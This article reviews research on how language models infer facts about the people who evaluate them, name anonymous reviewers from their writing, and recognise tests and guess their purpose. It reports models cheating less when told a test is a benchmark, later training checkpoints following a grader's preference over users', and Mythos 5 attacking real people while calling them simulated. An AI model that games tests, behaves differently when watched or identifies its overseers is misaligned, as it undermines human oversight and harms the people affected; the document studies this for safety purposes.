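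The evidence from real conversations is weaker. Neplenbroek and colleagues trained probes on Gemma and a newer Llama model. Probes on some of the later layers generally beat both random guessing and always guessing the most common answer, but the best scores were only about 40% when choosing among all the groups and about 70% when choosing between two. As with Kimi, the probes did best on English proficiency.

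*Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, found stronger signs of inference when artificial conversations contained stereotypical cues. Models may therefore respond more readily to stereotypes about a group than to the way its members ordinarily write.

*It's How You Ask* (2026) found that the writing style of a prompt changed a model's answers, but the name signed on it did not. The paper compared prompts in two gender-associated styles, signed with either a woman's or a man's name. Probes could identify the style more than 97.5% of the time, but the gender of the name at most 71.7% of the time. The change in answers is better evidence than the probe results, because a probe may only be detecting differences that are obvious in the text. It also suggests that an evaluator who changes the name on her prompts but keeps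 her usual style may not hide much.

### When the answers change

A user's stated political views can affect a chatbot's answers on other subjects. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) gave ChatGPT statements about guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes that matched the views of either Republican or Democratic voters in the United States, without naming a party. They then asked eight questions on other topics in new chats. The answers for the Republican persona referred more to "economy" and "local", and those for the Democratic persona more to "democracy" and "global".

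The experiment shows that ChatGPT can carry an inferred political leaning into unrelated answers. It is weak evidence that ChatGPT can detect a subtle leaning, because the experiment was small and the statements made the leaning fairly obvious. The effect appeared both when the researchers entered the views as standing instructions and when ChatGPT saved them to its memory. It was hard to predict what ChatGPT would save. It saved nothing when the researchers repeated the statements up to ten times, but eventually saved the views when they discussed the reasons behind them.

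Some personalised assistants condense past conversations into a profile. The profile can still influence later answers, so removing the original wording doesn't necessarily protect the user. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, found that an outsider could recover some of this information from an assistant's choices without seeing the profile. An evaluator's background could therefore affect tests she runs weeks later from the same account, and other people who deal with her assistant might learn about it.

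Earlier text can also change an answer without any inference about the user. Neplenbroek and colleagues added questions about salary, health, law, politics and benefits to the end of unrelated conversations. Average salary recommendations differed by at most $571 between the most distinct demographic groups, but by up to $20,000 between individual conversations. The conversation's topic mattered most. One model recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel and lower ones after conversations about looking for a job.

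An evaluator's own writing can therefore influence the behavior she is measuring. If she asks about economic policy after several messages that show her politics, she may mistake an answer that reflects her views for the model's own leaning. Averaging over many prompts won't remove this effect if a team of people with similar backgrounds wrote them all.

The answer an evaluator expects can be easier to infer than the evaluator's background, because evaluators often come close to stating that answer. The comment in the opening example, that a score looks too good, reveals which result the evaluator would find believable. It may also help a model guess that it is being tested.

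### Whether people can see it coming

People are not good at judging what their writing reveals. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 people in the United States short texts from SynthPAI, each of which allowed a model to infer one of eight personal facts. The participants rated how likely it was that each fact could be inferred, and did only a little better than chance.

The researchers then revealed the fact and asked the participants to rewrite the text so that a model could no longer infer it. Only 28% of the rewrites worked. Paraphrasing was the most common strategy and the least effective, presumably because a paraphrase such as "I wait ages to make that hook turn" still mentions the hook turn. Making the text more abstract or ambiguous worked better. ChatGPT's rewrites succeeded more often than the participants', and those from Rescriber, a tool designed to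 remove personal information, succeeded less often.

These participants knew which fact they were trying to hide, but an evaluator writing an ordinary prompt may not be looking for the risk and has to notice it first. Nearly half of the participants were concerned once they learned what a model could infer, but people may worry less about their own data. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users inferences from their own chat histories. The users were generally more curious than distressed, although most were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

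### Removing the clues

Conventional anonymisation tools look for names, places, dates and similar details. In 2023, Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit comments through a commercial tool from Microsoft Azure. GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from 86% to about 55%, even though the tool was supposed to remove every place name. Across the five kinds of fact the tool covered, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9% for the facts that readers had found easiest to infer, but only from 69.2% to 61.5% for the hardest.

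Such a tool can delete "Melbourne" but will probably leave "hook turn" in the text. *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026) makes a similar point about SynthPAI, where the clues lie in a comment's style, subject and context rather than in a few words that software could black out.

Language models do better, because they can look for the same clues as an attacker. Yan and colleagues tested two methods in which one model tries to infer a fact from a text and another rewrites the text to prevent this. When GPT-4o did the rewriting, the accuracy of its guesses fell from 71% to about 26% on the first synthetic collection. On SynthPAI, it fell from 71% to 42% with the older method and 34% with the newer one.

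Facts with only a few possible values are harder to protect. In a test with a smaller model, rewriting the text reduced accuracy on location from 74% to 7%, but accuracy on income fell only from 51% to 41%. Accuracy on gender fell from 79% to 53%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

Yan and colleagues also tested a defence that makes the inferring model refuse to answer. It reduced accuracy to below 7% on the four open models in their main comparison. They could not apply it to GPT-4o or Gemini because it needs access to a model's internal probabilities. Like GPT-4o's refusals to identify voices, the defence limits only what the model tells a user, so the low accuracy overstates how well it protects an overseer.

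A model that rewrites an overseer's text to remove the clues has to read the original first. If that model is the one under test, or if it saves the original where the tested model can open it, the rewriting does not hide the clues. Rewording a prompt can also change what the test measures.

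## Naming anonymous reviewers from a single text

A model may recognise an evaluator from her writing even if she never mentions her age, city or job. Author identification means naming a text's author from its style and content. Nobody seems to have published a test of it on people who evaluate AI systems. The closest group researchers have studied is anonymous peer reviewers, who also write critical assessments of technical work for a fairly small expert community.

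### One journalist's drafts

In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper gave Claude Opus 4.7 the first 125 words of an unpublished column about a foreign political comedy and asked who had written it. Claude named her. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument, she wrote that it also named her from a school progress report, a film review and a 15-year-old college application essay. It needed about 500 words to name her from a passage of a fantasy novel. ChatGPT named her twice, and Gemini named other writers.

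Piper had switched off Claude's memory of past chats. She got the same answer to the first test on a friend's computer and through the API, the interface programmers use, so Claude was probably not reading her account details. One reader suggested instead that Claude had learned that Piper likes to play this guessing game, which made her a likely answer. Tom Chivers got a similar result with a passage from his own 2019 book, according to Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026). His result is weaker evidence because the book may have been in Claude's training data.

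Claude failed to name friends of Piper's who had published little under their own names, but its guesses were close. Given messages that one friend had posted in a group chat, it named two other members of the group, both close friends of the writer. Piper attributes this to people picking up habits of style from those around them. A model could similarly misattribute a junior evaluator's comment to a better-known colleague on the same team.

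### Fifteen thousand unpublished reviews

Piper's test involved one prolific writer and a few of her friends. In December, *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reported a test on 15,136 reviews that 3,342 people had written for ICML 2020, a leading machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the record of who wrote each one had ever been public, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Each model received a single review and had to name its author without web access, a list of candidates or other writing samples.

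The paper's co-author Hal Daumé III had been a programme co-chair of the conference and had approval from his university's ethics board to analyse the reviews. He ran every experiment on them himself, and his co-authors never saw the reviews. The companies hosting the models received the text of each review but no names or email addresses. The paper reports only aggregate results and quotes none of these reviews.

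The table shows how often each model named the right person, on these reviews and on three of the study's other collections. Six people, including four co-authors of the paper, contributed 398 private reviews they had written. The public reviews came from journals that publish them with the reviewer's name, which the researchers removed. For Reddit, the models had to give the username.

| Model | ICML 2020 reviews | Private reviews | Public reviews | Reddit comments |
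|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 55.5% | 56.0% | 21.4% | 31.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.8% | 41.2% | 15.2% | 16.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 37.7% | 40.7% | 16.9% | 10.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22.3% | 9.3% | 13.0% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.4% | 2.5% | 5.7% | 5.3% |

Picking a name at random from the 3,342 reviewers would succeed about 0.03% of the time, so even DeepSeek's 5.4% is far above chance. The ICML figures count names with abbreviated first names or missing middle names as matches. With exact matching, Fable's score falls to 50.2%. Fable came out less than two months after Opus 5.5 and named nearly twice as many Reddit users.

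Giving Fable a list of candidates raised its accuracy from 55% to 76% on a sample of 2,000 reviews. The list contained the 3,672 reviewer names that ICML had published. Some reviewers had kept their names off it, so the highest possible score was 84%, and Fable named about nine in ten of the people it could have named. In a workplace the list of candidates is usually much shorter, perhaps the dozen people who can edit a document.

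### What gives a reviewer away

A model might identify a reviewer just by knowing who works on the paper's subject. To test this, Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only the title and abstract of the reviewed paper and asked who had reviewed it. It was right for 2% of the public reviews, compared with 28% when it had the review itself. Both figures exclude reviews that Pangram, an AI-text detector, classed as AI-generated. The subject alone therefore explains very little of the result.

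A paper's topic reveals much more about its authors than about its reviewers. For 34 recent papers on language technology, Opus named at least one author of 12% from five keywords, 53% from the title and abstract, and 76% from the full text. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, 2026) also found that models could often use titles and abstracts to narrow down a list of five candidate authors, and that they did this better than people. The paper attributes this to stable patterns in how researchers choose and frame problems. By analogy, a test that an evaluator designed may reveal more about who she is than her comments on a colleague's test.

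Only 106 of the 1,559 public reviews cited the reviewer's own papers, an obvious clue to who wrote them. Fable named the reviewer in 80% of those reviews and in 17% of the others.

The models also had to explain their answers. Fable's explanations were more likely to mention technical reasoning or earlier research when it was right about an ICML review, and tended to remark on the general format of a peer review when it was wrong. For one public review, it relied on the reviewer's description of himself as a wellbeing researcher, a specialist's view of a debate about economic growth, and British spelling.

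These explanations may not show how a model reached its answer. Piper thought many of Claude's were nonsense invented afterwards. Desai and colleagues found that 96% of the checkable outside facts in four other models' explanations had support online, but a true statement about a reviewer's career may not be what led the model to the name.

### Whom a model can name

The best predictor of whether a model could name a text's author was its familiarity with that person. Desai and colleagues measured this by giving the model only a name and asking it to rate its familiarity from 0 to 3. Fable named the reviewer for 76% of the ICML reviews by people it rated 3, and for none of those by people it rated 0. Opus did not name the writer of any of the 91 short stories and novel excerpts by people unfamiliar to it.

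Other measures of public writing gave similar results. Fable identified 69% of comments by Reddit users who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over a year, 13% of those by users with 50 posts or fewer, and 2% of those by users with none. Commenters in programming forums were especially easy to identify. Fable identified 79% of comments in the C++ forum, compared with 13% in an anthropology forum. Desai and colleagues suggest that developers may have included more programming discussions in the training data because these help models write code. If so, AI evaluators work in one of the professions whose members are easiest to identify.

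Among ICML reviewers, publication and citation counts were only weakly correlated with how often Fable named someone (0.13 and 0.11). An evaluator with few papers who posts often on forums may be easier to recognise than a highly cited colleague who seldom posts.

Longer texts were generally easier to attribute. Fable named the writer of 68% of the private collection's standard reviews but only 31% of its meta-reviews, which are much shorter texts in which a senior reviewer summarizes the others' opinions. Only two of the six contributors had written meta-reviews, so the two sets differed in who wrote them as well as in length. Fable named the writer of 14% of the stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000.

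An evaluator's comment is usually much shorter than any of these texts. Even the Reddit comments had at least 200 words, while the comment in the opening example, about a score that looked too good, is only a sentence or two. The study doesn't show that a model could name the evaluator from that alone. A long thread of her comments, or a detailed set of scoring instructions, would be closer to what the researchers tested.

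More reasoning helped mainly with people who were a little familiar to a model. On Reddit accounts that Fable rated very familiar, its accuracy was about 90% at every level of reasoning effort. On 19 accounts it rated a little familiar, accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest effort to 44% at the highest. The sample is small, but Opus and Gemini showed the same pattern. On unfamiliar accounts, Fable's accuracy rose only from zero to 8%. A person with little public writing is therefore fairly safe from this kind of recognition, although more people may become a little familiar to models as developers train them on more text.

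### How much a confident answer is worth

Fable stated its confidence in each answer, and Desai and colleagues compared this with its accuracy on the public texts, which included stories, papers, Reddit comments and signed reviews but not the ICML reviews. Its confidence averaged 17%, but 27% of its answers were right. A quarter of its answers had a confidence of at least 25%, and 87% of those were right, compared with about 7% of the rest. The stated confidence is therefore a poor estimate of the probability that an answer is right, but it separates good guesses from bad ones very well.

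Only 0.3% of Fable's answers named the wrong person with a confidence of 80% or more. Other models were less reliable. At the same 25% threshold, Opus was right 76% of the time, and Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol were right just over half the time. DeepSeek's average confidence was 43%, but it was right about 5% of the time.

The average accuracy of 27% thus greatly understates the risk of being identified for people the model knows well, and greatly overstates it for most others.

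The 87% figure also depends on who the writers are. On a team where few people have published anything, the model would confidently name fewer writers correctly, so errors like those in Piper's test could make up a larger share of its confident answers, though nobody has measured this.

### When the software supplies the name

Desai and colleagues ran nearly all of these tests through APIs because, in an early run, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had quoted the account holder's email address while attributing a text that person had written. This is direct exposure, because the model had access to the address.

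Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues explain in *user awareness in frontier models* that when someone logs in to Claude Code with an Anthropic account, the software includes the account's email address in the text the model receives. A coding agent may also find the user's name in personal files or in the settings of Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. When an evaluator works in such a tool, or in a shared document that shows each commenter's name, the model is more likely to learn her name from this information than from her prose style.

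Zhong and colleagues then tested whether the name made a difference. They gave Claude the identities of 280 people, including 70 well-known figures in AI and 70 invented people with the same employers, and set it tasks unrelated to who was asking. With the well-known figures, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just said it would. It also marked other answers lower, by 0.11 points out of 10. The largest effects involved a few individuals, most of them safety researchers.

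The invented employees produced smaller shifts in the same direction, so an evaluator unknown to the model may still affect its answers through the company name in her email address. Claude mentioned the user's identity in its reasoning in fewer than 1% of trials, so reading the reasoning would seldom reveal the name's influence. The average effects are small, and Zhong and colleagues did not find them obviously harmful, but a test run under an invented name can give a slightly different result from the same test run by a famous researcher.

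### Agents that can search the web

Fable had to rely on what it had learned in training. Three other studies from 2026 looked at agents, most of which could also search the web. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used the profiles of 338 people on the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers before giving the profiles to the agent. They also tried to identify scientists from interviews about how the scientists used AI, which Anthropic had published with some details removed. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) had already matched some of the same interviews to publications.

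Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, revisited two famous failures of anonymisation, Netflix's release of film ratings and AOL's release of search histories. In the table, precision is the share of proposed names or matches that were correct.

| Study | Material | Web access | Correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lermen and colleagues | 338 Hacker News profiles | Yes | 226 (67%) | 90% |
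| Lermen and colleagues | 33 interviews | Yes | 9 (27%) | 82% |
| Li | 24 interviews | Yes | 6 (25%) | 86% |
| Ko and colleagues | 40 AOL search histories | Yes | 10 (25%) | Not reported |
| Ko and colleagues | Netflix histories, matched from two altered ratings | No | 79% | Not reported |

These percentages are not directly comparable with Fable's. The Hacker News agent worked from a summary of everything a person had posted on the site, not from one text, and it could look up the facts it found there. Lermen and colleagues also warn that people who link to their own LinkedIn pages are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous users. The interviews and the AOL searches had no answer key, so the researchers had to check each match by hand. In the Netflix test, the agent had to find the right record among 1,000. GPT-5 did this more often than an older statistical method (56% to 60%),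 but Claude 4.5 did it only 53% of the time.

Having published little protects people less when a model can search the web. Some of the publications Li recovered were single-author theses, so one distinctive project was enough to identify the person. Each of Li's attempts cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes. Fable would probably need to have seen far more of someone's writing to identify them. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their transcripts and that removing details was a courtesy, "not a privacy safeguard".

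An agent may also identify someone without being asked. In a controlled test by Ko and colleagues, Claude 4.5 linked anonymised records to the right person in 16 of 20 cases where the task was ordinary analysis. A general instruction to protect privacy reduced such links but also made the agents worse at their assigned tasks. A workplace assistant asked only to summarise anonymous feedback could likewise work out who wrote it.

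### How far rewriting helps

The obvious defence is to let a model rewrite the text. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite each text twice to disguise the author's style while preserving the meaning. Opus and Argon then tried to name the authors. The table gives their accuracy before and after rewriting, averaged over the two versions.

| Texts | Opus 5.5, original | Opus 5.5, rewritten | Gemini 4 Argon, original | Gemini 4 Argon, rewritten |
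|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private reviews | 41% | 16% | 41% | 15% |
| Reddit comments | 17% | 10% | 10% | 7% |
| Public reviews | 21% | 15% | 24% | 15% |
| Stories | 20% | 16% | 19% | 16% |
| Papers | 35% | 31% | 32% | 25% |

Rewriting helped most with the private reviews, though Opus still named the writer about one time in six. It helped little with papers, probably because any rewriting that preserves the meaning also preserves the research problem and the argument. It protected well-known writers least. Opus identified who wrote 32 of the 34 stories by people it knew very well, and after rewriting it still identified an average of between 27 and 28. The test did not include Fable, the strongest model in the study, so rewriting may well protect less against the best available model.

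Asking an assistant to tidy a comment may hide the reviewer's identity less well than asking it to disguise their style. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) points out that ordinary paraphrasing, unlike rewriting meant to hide an author's style, can leave that style intact.

Text written largely by AI was much harder to attribute. Pangram flagged about half of the public reviews as AI-generated, and the models named the reviewers of only 1% to 4% of those. Reviewers who let AI write for them may also be less well known, which could explain some of the gap. In any case, an evaluator who had AI write her whole comment would also be delegating some of the judgement her employer wanted from her.

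Deleting old posts does not help against existing models, which have already learned from them. Refusals also offer little protection, since Opus and Fable refused fewer than 2% of requests through the API. Fable gave no answer for 323 of the 1,258 Reddit comments through Claude Code, compared with 14 through the API. This difference suggests that developers could make models refuse more often, but, as with voices, a model that refuses may still have recognised the person.

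### What a name adds

Identifying which member of a ten-person team wrote a comment yields at most 3.3 bits of information about authorship. If the evaluator is well known, her name also links the comment to her public record, including her employer, research and published opinions. A model that recognised a specialist in deception might reasonably guess that she was testing for deception. If it recognised her in several unsigned comments, it could also combine what they reveal, including clues to traits such as her location.

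A reviewer's name would not reveal her password, an answer key or a decision her team had kept to itself. Her name is evidence of a plan only if she is more likely to be writing when that plan exists. If she tests every model each month, whether or not the company intends to withdraw it, recognising her gives the model no evidence about a withdrawal. If she took part only in final reviews before a withdrawal, her name would be strong evidence, but the model would first have to know about that pattern. It would be more likely to find the pattern in the company's internal records than in anything she had published, and those records might state the plan outright.

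## Recognising a test and guessing its purpose

A model can often learn about a test from the test itself. In the opening example, the evaluator wrote a prompt to find out whether a model would cheat. The model might work out that the task is a test, that the test is about cheating, or that a program scores its output by comparing it with a stored answer.

A model that knows only that it is being tested can behave cautiously in general, but it has to guess which behaviour is being measured. If it also knows the test's purpose, it can behave well in that one respect. Knowing how the score is calculated may let it score well without doing the task properly. It could do this without suspecting a test, because people also grade and check real work.

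Most studies measure only whether models can tell that they are being tested. Researchers ask the model directly, read the reasoning it writes before it answers, or train a probe on its activations to distinguish tests from real use. Each method has a weakness. A direct question suggests the idea to the model. Written reasoning can leave out what the model has noticed, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 ranks that model among the most capable Anthropic has tested at controlling what its reasoning contains. A probe may find information that the model never uses.

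### Asking the model

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) was the first systematic measurement of how well models recognise tests. The researchers collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from public tests and others from real use, including both chats and longer agent tasks. The models had to judge whether each one came from a test.

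The results are given as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen test higher than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, reached 0.83, while the human comparison group reached 0.92. Both people and models were better at classifying agents' tasks than chats.

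Needham and colleagues also asked models what each test was meant to measure, with and without a list of possible answers. The models did far better than chance both ways. This is not very surprising, because a test's purpose is hard to hide. For example, a test for cheating has to give the model a chance to cheat.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) repeated the basic experiment on 37 open models, using 500 of the chats. The best model, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, and 24 of the 37 did better than chance. The paper's human score is 0.819, presumably lower than 0.92 because it covers only chats. Models with two billion parameters or fewer scored close to chance, but size mattered less than training. Within a family, versions trained to follow instructions scored 0.05 to 0.17 higher than those without that training, while a tenfold increase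 in size added only about 0.07. Letting a model reason before it answered made no reliable difference.

### Looking at the activations

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for the same distinction inside six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They used 16 pairs of short prompts from Hua and colleagues (2025). One prompt in each pair told the model it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator.

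For each layer of the model, they averaged the difference between the two sets of activations:

v = (1/16) Σ [a(xᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ⁻)]

Here a(xᵢ⁺) stands for the activations at the end of the i-th "real user" prompt and a(xᵢ⁻) for those at the end of its "evaluator" partner. The result, v, is a direction in activation space. To score a new prompt, the researchers measured how far its activations lay along that direction. A low score meant the new prompt's activations resembled those for the evaluator prompts.

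The researchers then tried the probe on real chatbot conversations and on questions from MASK, a test of honesty. In all six models, the probe separated the two with an AUROC above 0.7 at its best layer. Some of this result comes from choosing the best layer, since several other layers scored below 0.5, especially in the Olmo models. The researchers concluded from a control with random directions that the separation was not just a general property of the activations.

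The models seldom mentioned a test in their answers. GPT-5.4 rated 3,000 responses from each model to MASK questions and found no sign of suspicion in 93.9% to 99.8% of them. The probe was bad at predicting which responses would mention a test. The correlation between its scores and GPT-5.4's ratings never exceeded 0.19, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

That comparison is a little unfair to the probe. When only about 5% of responses show any suspicion, even a probe that ranked all of them above the rest would reach a correlation of only about 0.4. The more damaging result is that random directions did better than the probe in four of the six models.

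Even so, the direction can affect what a model writes. When Heidari and colleagues pushed the activations towards the evaluator side, GPT-5.4's average rating rose by between 0.2 and 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Stronger pushes sometimes damaged the answers or left them empty. The higher ratings are evidence that the model can use the distinction the probe found, but they don't show that it ordinarily does. A model may therefore have information about a test even if its reasoning doesn't mention one.

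The Olmo developers have released copies of their models from several stages of training, so Heidari and colleagues could also see when the distinction appeared. It was already present in the base models, before training to follow instructions, and became clearer after the first round of that training. Nayan and colleagues found a similar effect by asking models directly. Together, the two results are stronger evidence that this training plays a role than either would be alone.

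### Is it only the format?

Tests often look different from ordinary requests. They may have numbered options, tidy wording and no spelling mistakes. A model could score well in these experiments by recognising that style, without inferring anything about why someone wrote the prompt.

To check this, Nayan and colleagues used 5,733 prompts from a collection by Devbunova (2026) that varies format and context separately. Some of its real requests look like benchmark questions, and some of its test questions look like casual messages. This also happens in real use, such as when a student pastes a multiple-choice question into a chatbot. The table gives the AUROC on the original chats and on these controlled prompts.

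| Model | Original chats | Format controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Best model in each test | 0.714 | 0.622 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 0.676 | 0.508 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.644 | 0.491 |

The objection is right for Gemma and Llama. They recognised more than 90% of the test prompts that looked like benchmark questions, but they also mistook nearly all the real requests in that format for tests. The objection is only partly right for the best model, because its score of 0.622 is still better than chance.

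Devbunova had already found that probes trained to tell benchmarks from chats mostly detected the format, though training them on prompts that separated format from context recovered a real signal. The probe that Heidari and colleagues used could not have learned benchmark formatting from the 16 pairs of sentences it was trained on. But MASK questions and chatbot conversations differ in so many ways that format may still have helped it in the test.

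Evaluators should worry about a model that only reacts to a test's format as well as one that recognises the test. If a model refuses harmful requests more often when it sees benchmark formatting, a test in that format will make it look safer than it is, even if the model has no notion of being tested. The difference matters more when evaluators try to fix the problem, because new formatting may be enough for a model that reacts only to format, but not for one that recognises a test from its content.

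### Several abilities that barely move together

Nayan and colleagues argue that "evaluation awareness" covers several different things. A model may be able to pick out tests when asked, may encode the difference internally, or may change its behaviour when someone describes the situation differently. When they compared models' results across their experiments, only one of 15 correlations was significant, the one between a model's ability to pick out tests and its response to changes in the framing of harmful requests. A single "awareness" score would therefore be a poor guide to how far a model's behaviour in a test can be trusted.

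The behavioural results also contradict the idea that models behave well only when watched. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open models harmful requests, and the models complied 18.0% of the time on average. This fell to 13.2% when the models were told that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when they were told instead that the situation was real. Describing the situation as hypothetical increased compliance in some models, by 30 percentage points in the case of Qwen2-7B.

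A model can refuse less often without doing more harm. In a separate experiment with a small DeepSeek model, calling a task hypothetical reduced firm refusals from 16.5% to 10.7%, but compliance rose only from 11.2% to 11.4%. Ambiguous answers made up most of the difference.

### The latest Claude models

These open models are small by current standards, and the figures for leading models are much higher. In May 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) warned in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* that frontier models were increasingly able to recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. In December, it reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

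The model's suspicion was fairly specific, since the phrase "alignment evaluation" includes a guess about the test's purpose. But the model was only considering this possibility, which is far from being sure of it. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

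Anthropic had reported similar signs in earlier models. It found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than previous models did. It also reported significant rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about being graded in Claude Mythos 5, and noted that the model did not always put either into words.

For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used a stricter measure than the British institute. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each transcript from an automated audit of its behaviour, and a judge scored the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a critical post on the forum LessWrong, gives the results from the company's system card. Mythos 5.2 scored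 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

The 43% and 96% figures don't conflict. The British figure includes any case where the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, while Anthropic's leaves out cases where the model was suspicious but its suspicion didn't visibly affect its behaviour. The two organisations also used different tests.

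cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how suspicion changed the model's behaviour. The 43% could include a model that refused to cheat because it thought someone was watching, and one that did something reckless because it thought nothing was real. The first would make the audit too optimistic and the second too pessimistic. The complaint is fair, because a reader of the system card needs the direction of the effect to know how to correct for it.

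peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, offers one small measurement for Claude Fable 5.2. The test was a honeypot, a scenario built to tempt a model into misbehaving. With one added sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the share of attempts in which Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The sentence also told the model that it was being tested, so the experiment measures how Fable 5.2 reacts to that information and not how well it works it out for itself.

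The same post gives a reason to distrust very low cheating rates. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts across peralice's whole set of honeypots, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But it cheated on a task from an established coding benchmark whose scoring had real flaws. One task is weak evidence, but this contrast would be expected if Fable 5.2 could recognise honeypots.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Heidari and colleagues report that the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluators considered their results unreliable. Opus 4.6 also went beyond general suspicion and identified a particular test, BrowseComp.

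### Suspicion is not accuracy

All of the British institute's cases were tests, so a model that suspected a test in every conversation would have scored 100%. Judging how reliable the model's suspicions are also requires its false-alarm rate, the share of real conversations in which it suspects a test. Nobody seems to have published that rate for Mythos 5.2.

If the model also suspected a test in 96% of real conversations, its suspicion would carry no information. Suppose instead that it suspected a test in 10% of real conversations, and that one conversation in a thousand was a test. Fewer than 1% of its suspicions would then be correct, even though it noticed nearly every test. Before release, nearly everything the model sees is a test, so its suspicions would usually be correct even if it couldn't tell tests from real conversations.

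The clearest published false alarms come from the small open models that mistook real requests for tests because of how the requests were formatted. However, these models were answering a researcher's question, and may never have suggested on their own that the requests were tests.

The most serious case involving a frontier model comes from the British institute's own testing. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people rely on. Its targets were real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation to find out why. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people were simulated as part of the evaluation.

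Mythos 5 was right that it was in an evaluation but wrong about where the evaluation ended. A yes-or-no measure of awareness would have counted this as a success.

The investigation also suggests that a model's stated reasoning is a less reliable guide to what it believes. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even when it told researchers, in answer to a direct question, that the attack would harm real people. Its claim that the people were simulated may have been more an excuse than a belief. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other developers, though the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

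### What a grader wants

A model that knows how its work is scored may still ignore the scoring and do what its user asked. It is usually hard to tell whether a model is aiming for a high score or trying to follow the user's request, because the same work mostly achieves both. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two aims in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*.

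Researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that score well. The run included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which preference it followed. Later versions followed the grader's preference more often.

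The researchers supplied the models' beliefs about the grader's preferences. The study therefore shows what a model may do with such knowledge, but not whether a model could learn this from an overseer's comments or scoring instructions. A grader's preference about an answer is also much narrower than the intentions discussed earlier, such as a plan to withdraw a model. The run left out safety training, so the models that companies release may behave differently.

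The result still matters for scoring instructions, which often state the grader's preferences outright. If longer training makes models more inclined to follow a grader, those instructions need more protection than their routine appearance suggests.

### Making tests more realistic

The usual response is to make tests look more like real work. An evaluator can rewrite an artificial question in a natural style, remove phrases that reveal a test, or use a real flaw in a program as the temptation. A single phrase can greatly change the result. In the experiment with Fable 5.2, an evaluator who always included the sentence about a benchmark would have measured a cheating rate of 7%, about a fifth of the rate without it.

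Rewording a test affects whether models recognise it. Nayan and colleagues reworded questions from a dataset that tests whether a model can tell if its developers are overseeing it. Even the mildest version, a neutral paraphrase, significantly reduced the accuracy of 13 of 36 models, and average accuracy fell by about five percentage points. But the paraphrase made some models more accurate, so an evaluator can't assume that more natural wording will hide a test from the model she is studying.

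Rewriting can also change a model's answers without removing the information it has. Some rewrites pushed models' answers below chance, while probes on their activations still separated tests from real use with an AUROC above 0.98. As with the probes for users' traits, a figure this high may partly reflect obvious differences in the text. Even so, it suggests that a model's failure to name a test does not prove the test is convincing.

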